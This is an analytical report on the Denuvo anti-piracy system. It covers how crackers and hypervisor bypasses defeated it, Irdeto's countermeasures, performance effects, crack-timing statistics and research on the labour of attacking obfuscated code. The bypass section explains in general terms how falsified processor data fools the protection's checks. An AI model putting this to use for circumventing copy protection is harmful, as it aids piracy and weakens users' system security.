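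A full crack goes further and removes Denuvo from the executable. Maruccia, in *Denuvo removed from Resident Evil Requiem, improving performance over hypervisor-based crack*, says this work is time-consuming and very few developers will take it on. Between 2020 and 2025, apparently only two people kept doing it, first Empress and then voices38, both pseudonymous. Denuvo sued voices38 in September 2026, according to VGC's *Denuvo sues game hacker for releasing ‘cracks’ for 26 games*.

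Attackers can, however, reuse some of their work from one game to the next. In March 2026 voices38 announced that his tools for the 2024 version of Denuvo were ready and that the 2025 version was next, according to *Куди зник voices38, найвідоміший зламувач Denuvo* on the Ukrainian technology site GSMinfo. He called Resident Evil Requiem his hardest job so far, although he counted only two features in its protection that were new since the previous game he had cracked. In September he released cracks for five games in about 24 hours, Notebookcheck reported.

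He could have been saving up the five cracks, so they may have taken much longer to make than to release. But the pattern matches what Li and colleagues found for VMProtect and Themida, whose translation rules carried over from one version to the next. Much of a cracker's effort probably goes into each new version of Denuvo, and each further game built with that version then takes less work.

### False answers from below Windows

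In December 2025 a collective called MKDev published a proof of concept for a hypervisor bypass and demonstrated it on the game Persona 5 Royal. A hypervisor is software that runs beneath the operating system. Data centres use hypervisors to run several operating systems on one machine, and Windows uses one for some of its security features. Security researchers call the level where a hypervisor runs ring −1, because it has more control than the kernel in ring 0.

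The bypass exploits the fact that no protector can calculate which processor it is running on. Denuvo can disguise every calculation it makes, but to identify the processor it has to execute an instruction such as `cpuid` or read the information from Windows. Li and colleagues could use `cpuid` as an anchor for the same reason. A hypervisor can intercept such an instruction and set the result it returns. According to HotHardware, the bypass intercepts and changes the data that the protection tries to read, so the game runs without setting off the checks.

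In the jump example, the hypervisor makes every computer report the fingerprint 173, so the token 145 works on all of them. The game still calculates 60 in its own virtualized code, with all its checks running. The people who wrote the bypass have to know which facts about the machine the checks read, but not what the number was or where the game uses it. That is much less to learn than the inner workings of a large game.

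The bypass method also carries over from one game to the next. Every Denuvo game runs on Windows and the same few families of processor, so different games probably read mostly the same facts about the machine. TorrentFreak, a news site that covers piracy, reported in March 2026 that bypasses were much easier to develop than cracks and had cut the wait for a pirated copy from weeks to hours. TechSpot said that DenuvOwO, the main group using the method, was putting out tens of releases a day at that time.

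Maruccia reported in *Denuvo may have reached the end as every protected PC game is now crackable* that by late April every known Denuvo game had a crack or a working bypass, apart from a few virtual-reality titles. Tom's Hardware repeated the claim, which the pirates had announced themselves. Maruccia's evidence was a list that users of a Reddit forum maintain and nobody has audited, though those users would probably have noticed if a major game had neither a crack nor a bypass.

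The method was not completely automatic even then. Denuvo in the Mega Man Star Force Legacy Collection seems to have been slightly harder to get past, and it delayed DenuvOwO by a few days.

The bypass made users' computers less secure. Windows normally blocks low-level code that lacks a recognised signature, and it uses its own hypervisor to protect the kernel from tampering. Users had to switch off several of these defences to run the bypass, and the first version also required them to disable Secure Boot, which checks the software that starts a computer. They then installed a hypervisor written by strangers that had control over everything on the machine.

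Daniel Butschek, Irdeto's head of communications, warned TorrentFreak that this left systems more vulnerable. Irdeto is trying to stop people using the bypass, but the administrator of a large piracy forum gave much the same warning. He wrote that even users who trusted the developers and compiled the code themselves could lose their whole system to a single serious bug. One well-known distributor of pirated games refused to carry the bypasses until the developers removed the need to disable Secure Boot. As of the end of March, a few months after the first bypass appeared, TorrentFreak knew of no major incident linked to them. An intrusion at that level would be hard to detect, so the lack of reports is only weakly reassuring.

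The bypass was also unstable. It worked better on AMD systems, while Intel users reported serious performance problems and crashes, and some made further risky changes to get games working. A full crack has none of these problems because it runs as an ordinary program on an unaltered Windows. That is why some crackers kept making full cracks, which took longer, after the bypass had already made the same games available.

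A Linux variant followed in July 2026, and the hardware site GameGPU reported 173 working games. Windows games run on Linux through a compatibility layer, which handles the requests they would normally make to Windows. The layer is open source, so anyone can change its responses. Newer processors also let Linux itself intercept `cpuid`, and only older ones still need a hypervisor for that. The variant shows that the hypervisor was just one way to control the layer that reports the hardware to the game, which the user already controls on Linux.

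### Irdeto's countermeasure and the reply to it

Butschek told TorrentFreak in March that Irdeto was already working on updated versions for the affected games. He promised that performance would not suffer for players, and that Denuvo would not move into ring −1 or deeper into the kernel to counter the bypass.

That promise ruled out the most direct answer. A program in ring 3 can probably still detect a hypervisor beneath Windows, although Kirigiri, one of the bypass developers, argued that it could never do so properly. Intercepting an instruction takes time, so the program can measure how long `cpuid` takes and treat a slow result as a sign of a hypervisor. TorrentFreak listed such timing checks among Irdeto's options. A hypervisor can falsify the clock, but its developers then have to keep every clock that the game can read consistent.

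False alarms, which lock out paying customers, are a harder problem for Irdeto. Microsoft's hypervisor may be running on an ordinary Windows 11 machine, so Denuvo can't refuse to start whenever it finds one. It has to distinguish a legitimate hypervisor from one that is imitating it.

Another option is to make tokens expire sooner rather than counter the hypervisor. Notebookcheck's *Denuvo bolsters DRM in Steam games, even as hypervisor achieves piracy milestone* reported, citing a developer of the bypass, that some 2K games, including NBA 2K26, had begun to require an online check every 14 days. A pirated copy that depends on a fixed token would stop working when the token expired, unless someone supplied a new one or found a way to falsify the date. A bought copy would also stop working on a computer that stayed offline for more than two weeks, and HotHardware pointed out that such games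 would become unplayable if the servers ever disappeared.

The strengthened protection appeared in October 2026, in Star Wars: Galactic Racer. The Turkish technology site DonanımHaber's *Korsan oyunlara darbe* reported that the usual hypervisor method failed against it. Neither Irdeto nor the game's developer had confirmed anything, and the explanation came from people who had looked into why no pirated version had appeared. DonanımHaber also reported that about 60 games had become uncrackable as a result. That is doubtful, because updating a game does not affect older copies that pirates already have. GSMinfo puts the number of games that DenuvOwO had bypassed at "more than 60", so DonanımHaber's figure may be a garbled version of that number.

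The new version resisted attack for only weeks. An improved bypass appeared at the end of October and a full crack of the same game in November, according to GSMinfo's *Microsoft разрабатывает новую систему защиты для Windows 11*. GSMinfo gives no technical details of either, so it is unclear what Irdeto changed or how the attackers adapted.

Irdeto may not be responsible for the whole delay, either. TweakTown's *Piracy group behind hypervisor-based Denuvo bypasses disbands following Denuvo's lawsuit against voices38* (2026) reported that DenuvOwO had disbanded in late September, two weeks after the lawsuit, and that a member had cited legal action as a concern. Attackers therefore first faced the new protection just after the most productive group had left. If DenuvOwO had stayed, the update might have lasted only a few days, as the harder Mega Man version did.

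Windows Baseline Protection, which Microsoft announced on 17 November, could also help Denuvo. According to GSMinfo, it combines eight existing security features, including Secure Boot and driver signing, into a single result that a program can request before it starts. A game could then refuse to run if the user has switched off the defences that must be off for the bypass to work. Denuvo hasn't said that it will use the feature, and Microsoft plans the full release for 2027.

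Baseline Protection would suit Irdeto because Denuvo could stay in ring 3 and leave the low-level inspection to Windows. But Windows would still have to pass the result up to the game, and the bypass already falsifies results passed that way. Whether Baseline Protection stops the bypass will probably depend on whether something outside the user's control, such as a security chip or a remote server, confirms that the result is genuine.

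### Does Denuvo slow games down?

Players have complained for years that Denuvo hurts game performance, and the company has denied it for about as long. Complaints continued into November 2026 with Phantom Blade Zero; eTeknix's *Phantom Blade Zero’s Denuvo Protection Has Been Cracked* mentioned reports of stuttering.

The slowdowns measured for VMProtect and Themida make some effect on performance plausible. At 60 frames per second, a game has 16.7 milliseconds to prepare each frame. Suppose a routine takes 2 microseconds unprotected and virtualization slows it a thousandfold. If the game runs it once per frame, it takes 2 milliseconds, or 12 per cent of the available time.

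Average frame rates can also hide stutter. A check that takes 40 milliseconds and runs once every ten seconds lowers the average only from 60 to about 59.8 frames per second, but it freezes the picture for more than two frames each time. A company that looks at averages and a player who notices stutter could therefore both be right. Denuvo's real slowdown factor is not public, so these figures only illustrate the mechanism.

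Several people have compared games with and without Denuvo. In 2018, Joel Hruska of ExtremeTech did so for a number of games and found significantly higher frame rates and shorter loading times without it. That same year, the producer of the fighting game Tekken 7 blamed copy protection for the game's performance problems. His claim deserves some weight because he had no obvious reason to embarrass a supplier his company was paying.

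A newer figure is weak evidence of how much Denuvo slows a game. In April 2026 voices38, who was promoting his own release over a rival's, reported that one of his testers had seen an average difference of 11 frames per second in Resident Evil Requiem between his crack and the hypervisor version. The hypervisor version runs both Denuvo and an extra layer beneath Windows, so we can't tell how much of the difference Denuvo causes. Maruccia's report also doesn't give the starting frame rate, and a loss of 11 frames per second would be 18 per cent from 60 but under 6 per cent from 200.

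Resident Evil Village is the most informative case because we can compare three versions of it. In 2021 Richard Leadbetter of Digital Foundry, which tests games' technical performance, found that a pirated copy ran significantly better than the paid version. The crackers had removed a copy-protection system that Capcom, the publisher, had written and then protected with Denuvo. Capcom later released a patch that changed how the game used Denuvo, among other things, and Leadbetter found that the paid version then ran as well as the pirated one.

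The tests show that Denuvo can make a game slower, despite the company's blanket denial, but that it doesn't have to. Capcom removed the slowdown while keeping Denuvo, which suggests that the slowdown came from protecting code that ran too often. Avoiding that takes careful measurement, and Tom's Hardware points out that developers usually add the protection during the rush to finish a game.

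## How long have Denuvo-protected games lasted?

Crackers have taken from a few hours to more than a year to break Denuvo in a given game. Hitman 2 was circulating without working protection three days before its official release in 2018. Atomfall, released in March 2025, had no crack until October 2026, and many other games went years without one. Survival times have risen and fallen several times since 2014, and seem to depend at least as much on who was attacking Denuvo at the time as on how strong it was.

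### The baseline before Denuvo

Protected PC games used to be cracked almost as soon as they came out. Grimshaw (2010), in *How many days is a PC Game Pirate free?*, found that 63 per cent of then-current releases had a crack on or before release day, 84 per cent a day later and 92 per cent by the second day. The exact figures deserve little weight, because he worked for a company that sold protection and admitted that his sample was smaller than he would have liked. But he could name only five games that had lasted ten days or more.

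Splinter Cell: Chaos Theory lasted the longest of the five. Ubisoft published it in 2005 with a protection system called StarForce, and the cracking group Reloaded released a working copy on 26 May 2006, 424 days after the game came out. The system's vendor, also called StarForce, advertises 422 days and says it still holds the unofficial world record.

Grimshaw noticed that the games that resisted cracking used protection that was new at the time, and he argued that later games with the same system are cracked sooner because crackers have had practice. One of his own examples contradicts this. BioShock lasted 10 days in 2007, and Alone in the Dark lasted 55 days in 2008 even though it used the same online activation. Denuvo's history fits his argument better.

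### New versions and the groups that broke them

Denuvo grew out of the company that made SecuROM, the activation system in those two games. According to Kotaku Australia, Denuvo aims to keep games uncracked for at least 60 days.

On 1 December 2014, the Chinese group 3DM announced that it had broken the protection on Dragon Age: Inquisition, which had been out for about two weeks. SiliconANGLE's *Denuvo, the “uncrackable” DRM on Dragon Age* (2014) reported this the next day. GamesIndustry.biz later wrote that a cracked version was online only after the game had been on sale for a month. The difference may be the time between 3DM's announcement and the release of a copy that people could reliably play.

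Denuvo then upgraded its software, and 3DM struggled to crack Just Cause 3, released in December 2015. In January 2016 the group's founder, known as Bird Sister, predicted that there might be no cracked games left within two years. A month later 3DM, one of the best-known groups working against Denuvo, stopped cracking games for a year, saying it wanted to see whether legitimate sales grew. Its absence would have made Denuvo safer even if the software had not improved.

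Two attacks followed within days of each other in August 2016. The Next Web (2016) reported that a Bulgarian hacker called Voksi had found a bypass that let people play Doom and Just Cause 3 without paying. Denuvo soon closed it. According to PCGamesN (2016), copies already pirated would stop working at the next activation check.

In the other attack, CONSPIR4CY fully cracked Rise of the Tomb Raider 193 days after its release. TorrentFreak's *Denuvo Weakens After ‘Inside’ Gets Cracked in Record Time* (2016) describes CONSPIR4CY as a reported collaboration between the groups CPY and CODEX. It cracked Inside about six weeks after the game's release on 7 July. A colleague of Voksi's guessed that the actual work on Inside had taken two weeks, counting from the Tomb Raider crack.

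CPY cracked Just Cause 3 at the end of February 2017, according to TorrentFreak (2018). The game came out in December 2015, so Denuvo had protected it for at least about 425 days, narrowly beating the record that StarForce still claims. However, Voksi's bypass had briefly opened the game after about eight months, so Denuvo beat the record only if a bypass doesn't count.

Survival times fell sharply in 2017, partly because of a group called STEAMPUNKS. According to Codex Gamicus, a fan-written wiki, the group released working licence generators for most of the uncracked games that used version 3 of Denuvo. A licence generator supplies an answer that the protection accepts, so it does not have to remove anything from the game. By the distinction that Tom's Hardware draws, that is closer to a bypass than a crack, and some of the "cracks" that the press counted in 2017 should probably be counted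 as bypasses. The wiki adds that STEAMPUNKS allegedly packed its generators with VMProtect, a commercial protector, which would have hidden how they worked.

That summer, Sonic Mania, Tekken 7 and Prey lasted between four and nine days. Techdirt's *Multiple Titles Using Denuvo Cracked On Release Day* (2017), quoting Ars Technica, listed four games that were cracked almost at once: Total War: Warhammer II and FIFA 18 in September, and Middle-earth: Shadow of War and South Park: The Fractured but Whole in October.

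The reports sometimes differ by a day. Wccftech's *Total War* (2017) dated the Warhammer crack to the day after release rather than release day, and TechPowerUp's *Where Art Thou, Denuvo?* (2017) gave Shadow of War two days instead of one. A one-day difference can double the recorded survival time of a game cracked after a day, though it hardly matters for a game that lasted a year.

Assassin's Creed Origins came out at the end of October 2017 with Denuvo, VMProtect and Ubisoft's own Uplay protection. The group CPY took a little over three months to crack it, according to *Assassin’s Creed Origins Denuvo + VMProtect Combo Hacked Three Months After Launch* (Palumbo, 2018).

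A new version of Denuvo, rather than VMProtect, may explain those three months. DSOGaming pointed out during the wait that five other games using the new version were still uncracked, among them Sonic Forces and Star Wars Battlefront 2. TechPowerUp's *Denuvo 4.8 Has Fallen* (2018) reported on 23 January that Sonic Forces had been cracked, and CPY announced its crack of Origins about twelve days later.

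So the extra layers may have delayed the crack by only a couple of weeks beyond what the new Denuvo version achieved by itself. Even that is uncertain, because CPY may have started with the easier game. The comparison is also slightly imprecise because sources disagree about which Denuvo version Origins used. Palumbo gives it as 4.8, while PCGamesN's *Pirates claim to have finally cracked Assassin's Creed Origins* gives it as 4.9.

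TechPowerUp's *Denuvo Responds to 4.8 Bypass with Updated 5.0 Protection* reported that Denuvo had quietly prepared version 5.0 in advance because it expected 4.8 to be broken. Newer versions did not always last long. KitGuru reported in November 2018 that version 5.2 had lasted four days, from the release of Football Manager 2019 on 1 November until the group FCKDRM broke it on the 5th.

Two games with the same version of Denuvo could also last for very different lengths of time. With version 4.9, Shining Resonance Refrain lasted one day, while Monster Hunter: World was still uncracked about three months after its PC release. KitGuru says it had held for ten months, but that must count from the console release.

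TorrentFreak reported that CPY cracked Just Cause 4 on 5 December 2018, one day after release. The same group had taken more than a year to crack Just Cause 3. Most of that difference is probably due to practice, as Grimshaw would have predicted. Some games still took longer to crack that year. PC Gamer's *Denuvo DRM cracks seem to be happening faster and faster* lists 36 days for Assassin's Creed: Odyssey, 63 for FIFA 19 and 64 for Shadow of the Tomb Raider.

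### Early copies and unprotected duplicates

Some of the shortest survival times reflect mistakes by publishers. TorrentFreak's *Hitman 2’s Denuvo Protection Cracked Three Days Before Launch* counted from the official release date of 13 November 2018, but people who had pre-ordered the game could play it from 9 November. Freezenet's *Denuvo DRM Used in HitMan 2 Cracked Days Before Release* dates the crack to 10 November, so the protection lasted one day after the game first became playable.

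Final Fantasy XV, in March 2018, is harder to interpret because the pirates exploited a file that the publisher had given out too early. Sources differ on which file it was. Freezenet, quoting Ars Technica, traces the early leak to a copy that customers could download before release, in which the publisher had left the main program file unencrypted. Codex Gamicus says that 3DM used the program file from the free demo.

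In 2019 PC Gamer listed both Rage 2 and Devil May Cry 5 as lasting zero days, because someone had uploaded a version of each game without Denuvo. Bethesda had used Denuvo on the Steam copy of Rage 2 but not on the copy sold through its own shop, and it removed Denuvo from the Steam copy two days later.

The other four 2019 games on PC Gamer's list lasted 4, 6, 6 and 13 days, an average of 7.25. Including Rage 2 and Devil May Cry 5 as zeros lowers the average to 4.8, although nobody had to break any protection to copy those two games. The higher average is therefore the better measure of how long Denuvo resists attack. A publisher deciding whether to buy Denuvo should probably use the lower one, because an unprotected file can be pirated however it got out.

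### The years with two crackers

After the quick cracks of 2017 to 2019, Denuvo games lasted longer. Tom's Hardware reports that the vast majority remained uncracked between 2020 and 2025, and that most of the others were cracked long after release. Denuvo issued more updates in those years, but only Empress and, later, voices38 were still attacking it.

Empress cracked Hogwarts Legacy in February 2023, 12 days after its release. She typically asked for 500 dollars to crack a game and let her followers vote on which one to attack next. A game that lost the vote could stay uncracked for years, so it would look better protected than Hogwarts Legacy in a list of survival times, even if its protection was identical. She announced her retirement in late 2025, citing her health and disillusionment with the piracy scene.

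Some games from this period seem to have lasted longer than any before them. UNIAN's *Хакери вперше "зламали" всі ігри з сумнозвісним Denuvo, але є нюанс* (2026) dates the pirates' claim to have broken every Denuvo game to 27 April 2026, and lists EA Sports FC 24, released in 2023, among the last broken. That game would have lasted about two and a half years.

The same list, however, includes Far Cry 5, which CONSPIR4CY had already cracked in April 2018, according to Sobiraj (2026) in *Voices38 brachte fünf Denuvo-Cracks auf einen Streich*. It is probably listed because publishers can add new protection when they update a game, as Kotaku Australia describes, so people who want the latest version have to wait for another crack. A game's survival time ends with its first crack, so Far Cry 5 has not been a survivor since 2018.

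### Two clocks in 2026

Since the hypervisor bypass arrived, a game has had two survival times, one until a bypass appears and one until a crack works without a hypervisor. Pirates had a bypass for Resident Evil Requiem within about an hour of its release, according to Tom's Hardware. TorrentFreak's *Game Pirates Beat Denuvo with Hypervisor Bypasses* also reports release-day bypasses for Crimson Desert and Life is Strange: Reunion. Players who wanted a copy that runs without a hypervisor had to wait longer.

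Resident Evil Requiem was cracked about six weeks after release. Ganesan (2026), in *Resident Evil Requiem Denuvo Protection Fully Cracked Weeks After Release*, reported the crack on 13 April and said the game had lasted under 40 days, which is slightly too short if the crack appeared around that date. The cracker, voices38, said that cracking a game took him about two weeks with the tools he had built. Less than a month before cracking Requiem, he had cracked Doom: The Dark Ages, which Maruccia, in *Doom*, calls the first major Denuvo game of 2025 to be cracked.

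An altered program counts as a crack here if Denuvo's checks no longer work in it, even if some of Denuvo's code is still in the file. Not everyone accepts the word. TechRadar's *No, cracked versions of Resident Evil Requiem aren't performing better* argues that the voices38 release leaves Denuvo in the game and only tricks it. ITHome (2026) avoids the word because its readers disagree about it, but VGC describes voices38's releases as patches aimed directly at Denuvo's checks.

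He cracked the next games faster. *Denuvo тріщить по швах* (InternetUA, 2026) reports that Capcom's Pragmata took him a month and that he cracked Lego Batman: Legacy of the Dark Knight almost as soon as it appeared on Steam in May. It concludes that his tools had come to work on almost all new releases.

Sobiraj is more sceptical and thinks most of the work is still manual. He says an old version of one of the tools made voices38's crack of Anno 1800 crash on some computers. Phantom Blade Zero, which came out months after Lego Batman, supports his view to some extent. It still took voices38 more than three weeks to crack, although eTeknix calls it one of the most talked-about targets for piracy groups.

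The cracks voices38 released for older games can make Denuvo look stronger than it was. His September 2026 batch included Mortal Kombat 1, which was three years old, and Metal Gear Solid V, which was eleven. A month later he released a crack for Atomfall, 559 days after the game came out. That delay doesn't show that Atomfall had better protection than Requiem. A bypass for Atomfall had existed since April at the latest, if UNIAN's milestone is right, and voices38 had probably just not got round to the game.

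There are still few attackers, and their number can change within weeks, as it did when the bypass group DenuvOwO broke up in September. *DenuvOwO Cracks gehören nun offenkundig der Geschichte an* (Sobiraj, 2026) reports that a piracy forum user suspected the group's releases contained the bypass's source code, which would let others continue the work. The improved bypass of late October suggests that somebody did continue it.

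After Denuvo sued him, voices38 released nothing for about a month, until his crack of Atomfall. Denuvo's lawyers were trying to identify him through his accounts on Discord, Reddit and Steam. If they succeed, games could last much longer before anyone fully cracks them, even if Denuvo's software doesn't improve.

Other crackers might fill the gap. In early September Sobiraj wrote that the group RUNE was active, but only with games whose publishers had just removed Denuvo. Two weeks later Kicevski (2026), in *Assassin's Creed Mirage Crack Removes Denuvo and VMProtect*, reported a RUNE release that strips out both protections, which the group presented as a proof of concept. voices38 had already released a crack of Mirage in March, but if Kicevski is right, how long Denuvo resists cracking no longer depends on one person. Sobiraj also names 0xZeOn, who had previously repaired Empress's cracks,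 as a cracker to watch.

### Dates for selected games

This table is a selection, because no complete, audited dataset of release, crack, bypass and withdrawal dates appears to be public. It leans towards very fast and very slow cracks, since those made the news. Days run from the official PC release, and a dash means the named sources give no date for a first bypass.

| Game | Release | First crack | First bypass | Days elapsed | Source |
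| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Splinter Cell: Chaos Theory (StarForce) | March 2005 | 26 May 2006 | – | 424 | StarForce and Grimshaw, who both give 422 |
| Dragon Age: Inquisition | November 2014 | December 2014 | – | about 14 to 30 | SiliconANGLE, GamesIndustry.biz |
| Just Cause 3 | December 2015 | end of February 2017 | August 2016 | at least 425 to crack, about 8 months to bypass | TorrentFreak, The Next Web |
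| Rise of the Tomb Raider | January 2016 | August 2016 | – | 193 | TorrentFreak |
| Inside | 7 July 2016 | August 2016 | – | about 42 | TorrentFreak |
| Total War: Warhammer II | 28 September 2017 | by 29 September 2017 | – | 0 to 1 | Techdirt, Wccftech |
| Middle-earth: Shadow of War | October 2017 | by 12 October 2017 | – | 1 to 2 | Techdirt, TechPowerUp |
| South Park: The Fractured but Whole | October 2017 | October 2017 | – | under 1 | Techdirt |
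| Assassin's Creed Origins | end of October 2017 | early February 2018 | – | about 100 | Palumbo, PCGamesN |
| Hitman 2 | 13 November 2018 | 10 November 2018 | – | −3 | Freezenet |
| Just Cause 4 | 4 December 2018 | 5 December 2018 | – | 1 | TorrentFreak |
| Atomfall | 27 March 2025 | 7 October 2026 | by 27 April 2026 | 559 to crack, at most 396 to bypass | ITHome, UNIAN |
| Doom: The Dark Ages | May 2025 | March 2026 | by 27 April 2026 | about 10 months to crack | Maruccia, UNIAN |
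| Resident Evil Requiem | late February 2026 | by 13 April 2026 | release day | about 40 to 45 to crack, 0 to bypass | Ganesan, Tom's Hardware |
| Pragmata | April 2026 | about a month later | – | about 30 | InternetUA |
| Lego Batman: Legacy of the Dark Knight | May 2026 | at launch | – | 0 | InternetUA |
| Star Wars: Galactic Racer | October 2026 | November 2026 | end of October 2026 | several weeks to crack | GSMinfo |
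| Phantom Blade Zero | autumn 2026 | November 2026 | reportedly at release | about 25 to crack, 0 to bypass | eTeknix, for the crack |

### Why the average of cracked games misleads

Averaging the right-hand figures in such a table would not show how long protected games typically last, because only cracked games have a figure. An invented example shows how large the error can be.

Suppose that ten games come out on the same day. Crackers break four of them, on days 5, 20, 40 and 90. Nobody cracks the other six, and their publishers remove Denuvo on day 180. The four cracked games lasted

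(5 + 20 + 40 + 90) / 4 = 38.75 days

on average. A publisher who saw only that number would expect about five and a half weeks of protection. Yet six of the ten games, or 60 per cent, were still uncracked after day 90. The median survival time, the day by which crackers have broken half the games, was never reached.

The six uncracked games are censored observations, meaning that each lasted at least 180 days but we can't know how much longer it would have held. Counting each as 180 days gives a lower limit of 123.5 days for the average across all ten games, more than three times the average for the four cracked games.

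Publishers rarely all withdraw protection on the same day, so statisticians use a calculation called the Kaplan–Meier estimate. On each day with a crack, it multiplies the share of games surviving so far by

1 − (games cracked that day / games still protected and uncracked just before)

Games whose publishers have removed Denuvo drop out of the lower number from then on. They count as survivors for as long as they were exposed to attack, and afterwards they count neither for nor against the protection. Now suppose that three of the six publishers remove Denuvo on day 30 instead of day 180:

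| Day | What happens | Games at risk just before | Estimated share surviving |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | one crack | 10 | 0.90 |
| 20 | one crack | 9 | 0.80 |
| 30 | three withdrawals | 8 | 0.80 |
| 40 | one crack | 5 | 0.64 |
| 90 | one crack | 4 | 0.48 |
| 180 | three withdrawals | 3 | 0.48 |

The median is now 90 days, although the cracks happened on the same days as before. The average for the cracked games is still 38.75 days because it excludes the withdrawals.

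InternetUA reports that publishers such as Square Enix often remove Denuvo about six months after release to save on the licence. Vice reports that the studio behind Inside removed it within months, but CONSPIR4CY had already cracked the game by then, so Inside counts as a crack, not a censored observation. If nobody had cracked a game before its publisher removed Denuvo, its survival time is censored on the day of removal. This rule matters for RUNE's releases of games that had just lost Denuvo, because they look like cracks in a list of pirated games.

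The Kaplan–Meier estimate also assumes that the withdrawn games would have been as likely to be cracked as those that stayed protected. This is doubtful for Denuvo, because publishers have most reason to keep paying for protection on games that still sell well, which are also the games crackers most want. Maruccia gives the example of Black Myth: Wukong, a very popular 2024 game that still had Denuvo in 2026. If the withdrawn games were mostly less attractive targets, the estimate would somewhat understate Denuvo's resistance to cracking.

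Averaging only cracked games can also overstate survival time. The cracks that voices38 released in the autumn of 2026 included several for games that were years old, so the games' average survival time would be very long, even though he cracked Lego Batman at launch that same year. Grouping games by release date avoids this, as long as uncracked games are still counted.

Recent games need two calculations, one for the time until a crack and one for the time until the first pirated copy of any kind. Requiem would count as about 40 days in the first and zero in the second.

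## How much labour does breaking protected code take when it is measured?

The time between a game's release and its crack is a poor measure of the labour involved. Atomfall stayed uncracked for 559 days, yet the cracker voices38 may have spent only a couple of weeks on it. To measure the labour, researchers have to watch the attack or persuade the attackers to report how long they worked, and they have rarely managed to do either.

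*Evaluation Methodologies in Software Protection Research* (De Sutter, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2024) surveys 571 peer-reviewed papers on obfuscation and attacks against it, all published before 2023. Only 20 (3.5 per cent) report experiments in which people performed tasks, and most of those experiments ended within hours. Professional security experts took part in only three. In one, five experts had 80 minutes, and in another, a mixed group had an hour. Experts had 30 days in the third, so almost all the evidence on long professional attacks comes from that one project.

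The programs under attack are also usually small. In research on protecting legitimate software, 52 per cent of the sample sets contained toy programs, such as a lone sorting routine, and more than half of those sets contained only toy programs. About a quarter of the papers that used only toy programs dealt with virtualization. Toy programs are a poor match for how virtualization is really used, because developers virtualize a few functions in a large program and the attacker has to find them first.

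Only six commercial protectors, including VMProtect, Themida and Code Virtualizer, appear in five or more of the papers, and all six have free demo versions. The more advanced products, including those of Denuvo's owner Irdeto, are nearly absent. De Sutter and colleagues blame licence terms that stop independent researchers from testing such products and publishing the results. This may be partly why so much public knowledge of Denuvo comes from crackers and hobbyists.

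Designers of new protections measure overhead more often than strength. Of 248 papers that built obfuscation for legitimate software, 79 per cent measured overhead such as slowdown or file size. Only 39 per cent measured how far the obfuscation hindered an analysis, and 37 per cent did not measure its strength in any way.

### Thirty days with professional hackers

The 30-day experiment was part of Aspire, an EU-funded research project that built a set of software protections. Three security companies, Nagravision, SafeNet and Gemalto, applied the protections to their own Android programs. They then had penetration testers, whose job is to attack a client's systems, try to break the protected programs. *How Professional Hackers Understand Protected Code while Performing Attack Tasks* (Ceccato, Tonella and colleagues, 2017) is the first published analysis of the testers' reports.

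One team had to defeat the copy protection of a media player of about 6,500 lines. Another had to forge a key for a licence manager roughly nine times that size. A third had to generate valid one-time passwords without credentials, in a system of nearly 340,000 lines. Each company's experts chose the combination of protections they thought would work best. De Sutter and colleagues count seven to nine protections on each program, far more than in nearly all the other experiments.

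Ceccato, Tonella and colleagues explain in *Understanding the Behaviour of Hackers while Performing Attack Tasks* why even this experiment produced no timesheet. The teams worked full-time for the 30 days, but their employers would not accept video or screen recording. The researchers gave them a report template that asked what share of the time each activity took, and no team filled that part in. The reports are confidential, so the researchers could publish only an account of how the testers worked, based on 459 notes the researchers attached to passages in the reports.

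The testers first narrowed down which parts of the program to examine. They watched when it read files or used the network, searched it for revealing text and looked for libraries they recognised, because the secret was likely to be near these. Then they guessed which protections were in place, estimated the effort each possible attack would take and chose the one that needed the least. One team, for example, stopped trying to read a library in a disassembler when obfuscation made this hard. Testers also copied protected functions into small programs of their own and ran them there, or substituted fake versions of the system functions that a protection used.

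They regarded undoing a protection as difficult and labour-intensive, and often left it in place while changing its inputs or behaviour. Heumann, with his 2,000 hooks in Hogwarts Legacy, and the developers of the hypervisor bypass took a similar approach.

Some of the labour had little to do with obfuscation. One report describes problems with Android's limits on network access and file size. The testers also spent considerable effort moving their tools to Android and automating attacks so that others could repeat them. Someone who needed to succeed only once could have skipped part of that work. The 30 days are therefore a rough guide to how well the protections themselves resisted attack.

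### Eight small programs and one amateur

Aspire also ran a public challenge with eight programs of 78 to 209 lines, each of which checked a secret key of 64 characters. The first person to recover the key from a program won 200 euros. One experienced amateur broke five of the eight:

| Program | Main protection | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Anti-debugging, plus code and data downloaded while the program runs | Held |
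| 2 | Key stored as 16 encoded numbers | Broken |
| 3 | Encoded data and anti-debugging | Broken |
| 4 | Main function virtualized | Broken |
| 5 | White-box cryptography and anti-debugging | Broken |
| 6 | Server that checks for tampering, plus downloaded code | Held |
| 7 | Tangled control flow and anti-debugging | Broken |
| 8 | Server that compares the key one character at a time | Held |

White-box cryptography is encryption code written to hide its key from someone who can inspect the program as it runs. All eight programs also contained opaque predicates and other obfuscation.

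The three programs that weren't broken all depended on a server, while the attacker could run the other five entirely on his own computer. This fits the idea that a protector's main weakness is having to ship everything needed to run the program. But the evidence is thin, because the prizes were small and nobody knows how hard other people tried. The winner was also new to Linux and to the ARM processors used in phones, and he had trouble with a networking library, which he blamed on his own device. He may have failed to break the server-based programs partly because he couldn't get them to work.

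He took shortcuts where he could. In one case he set breakpoints, which pause a program at a chosen place, after the checksum code had run. In another he used brute force, because the encryption handled each 16-byte block separately and guessing therefore took little computation.

The virtualized program was the last to be broken. Aspire had reused a publicly available interpreter, and the amateur compared the interpreter's source code with the decompiled challenge to see what the project had changed. The same shortcut would require VMProtect's source code, which was secret until version 3.5 leaked.

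### Timing people on plain and obfuscated code

Controlled experiments give people the same task on plain and protected versions of a program. Viticchié and colleagues (2016), in *Assessment of Source Code Obfuscation Techniques*, tested VarMerge, which combines several variables into one. In an invented example, x = 5 and y = 3 become the single number 5003, and any code that needs x has to extract it first. Students carried out two attack tasks on two C programs, and VarMerge cut successful attacks per unit of time to a sixth.

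That doesn't necessarily mean that a successful attack took six times as long. If half as many students succeed and each success takes three times as long, the rate also falls to a sixth:

1/2 × 1/3 = 1/6

The difference matters to publishers because a protection that stops half of all attackers is of little use if any of the others can share a crack with everyone.

*Empirical Assessment of the Code Comprehension Effort Needed to Attack Programs* (Regano, Canavese and colleagues, 2025) reports a much larger experiment, with 152 master's students. The students had to understand small C programs protected with control-flow flattening, which cuts a function into blocks and lets a central dispatcher choose the next one. In one version, opaque predicates also disguised the dispatcher's choice. The researchers describe the experiment as the first to measure the effect of layering obfuscations like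 this. They found that standard measures of code complexity correlated with the likelihood of a successful attack.

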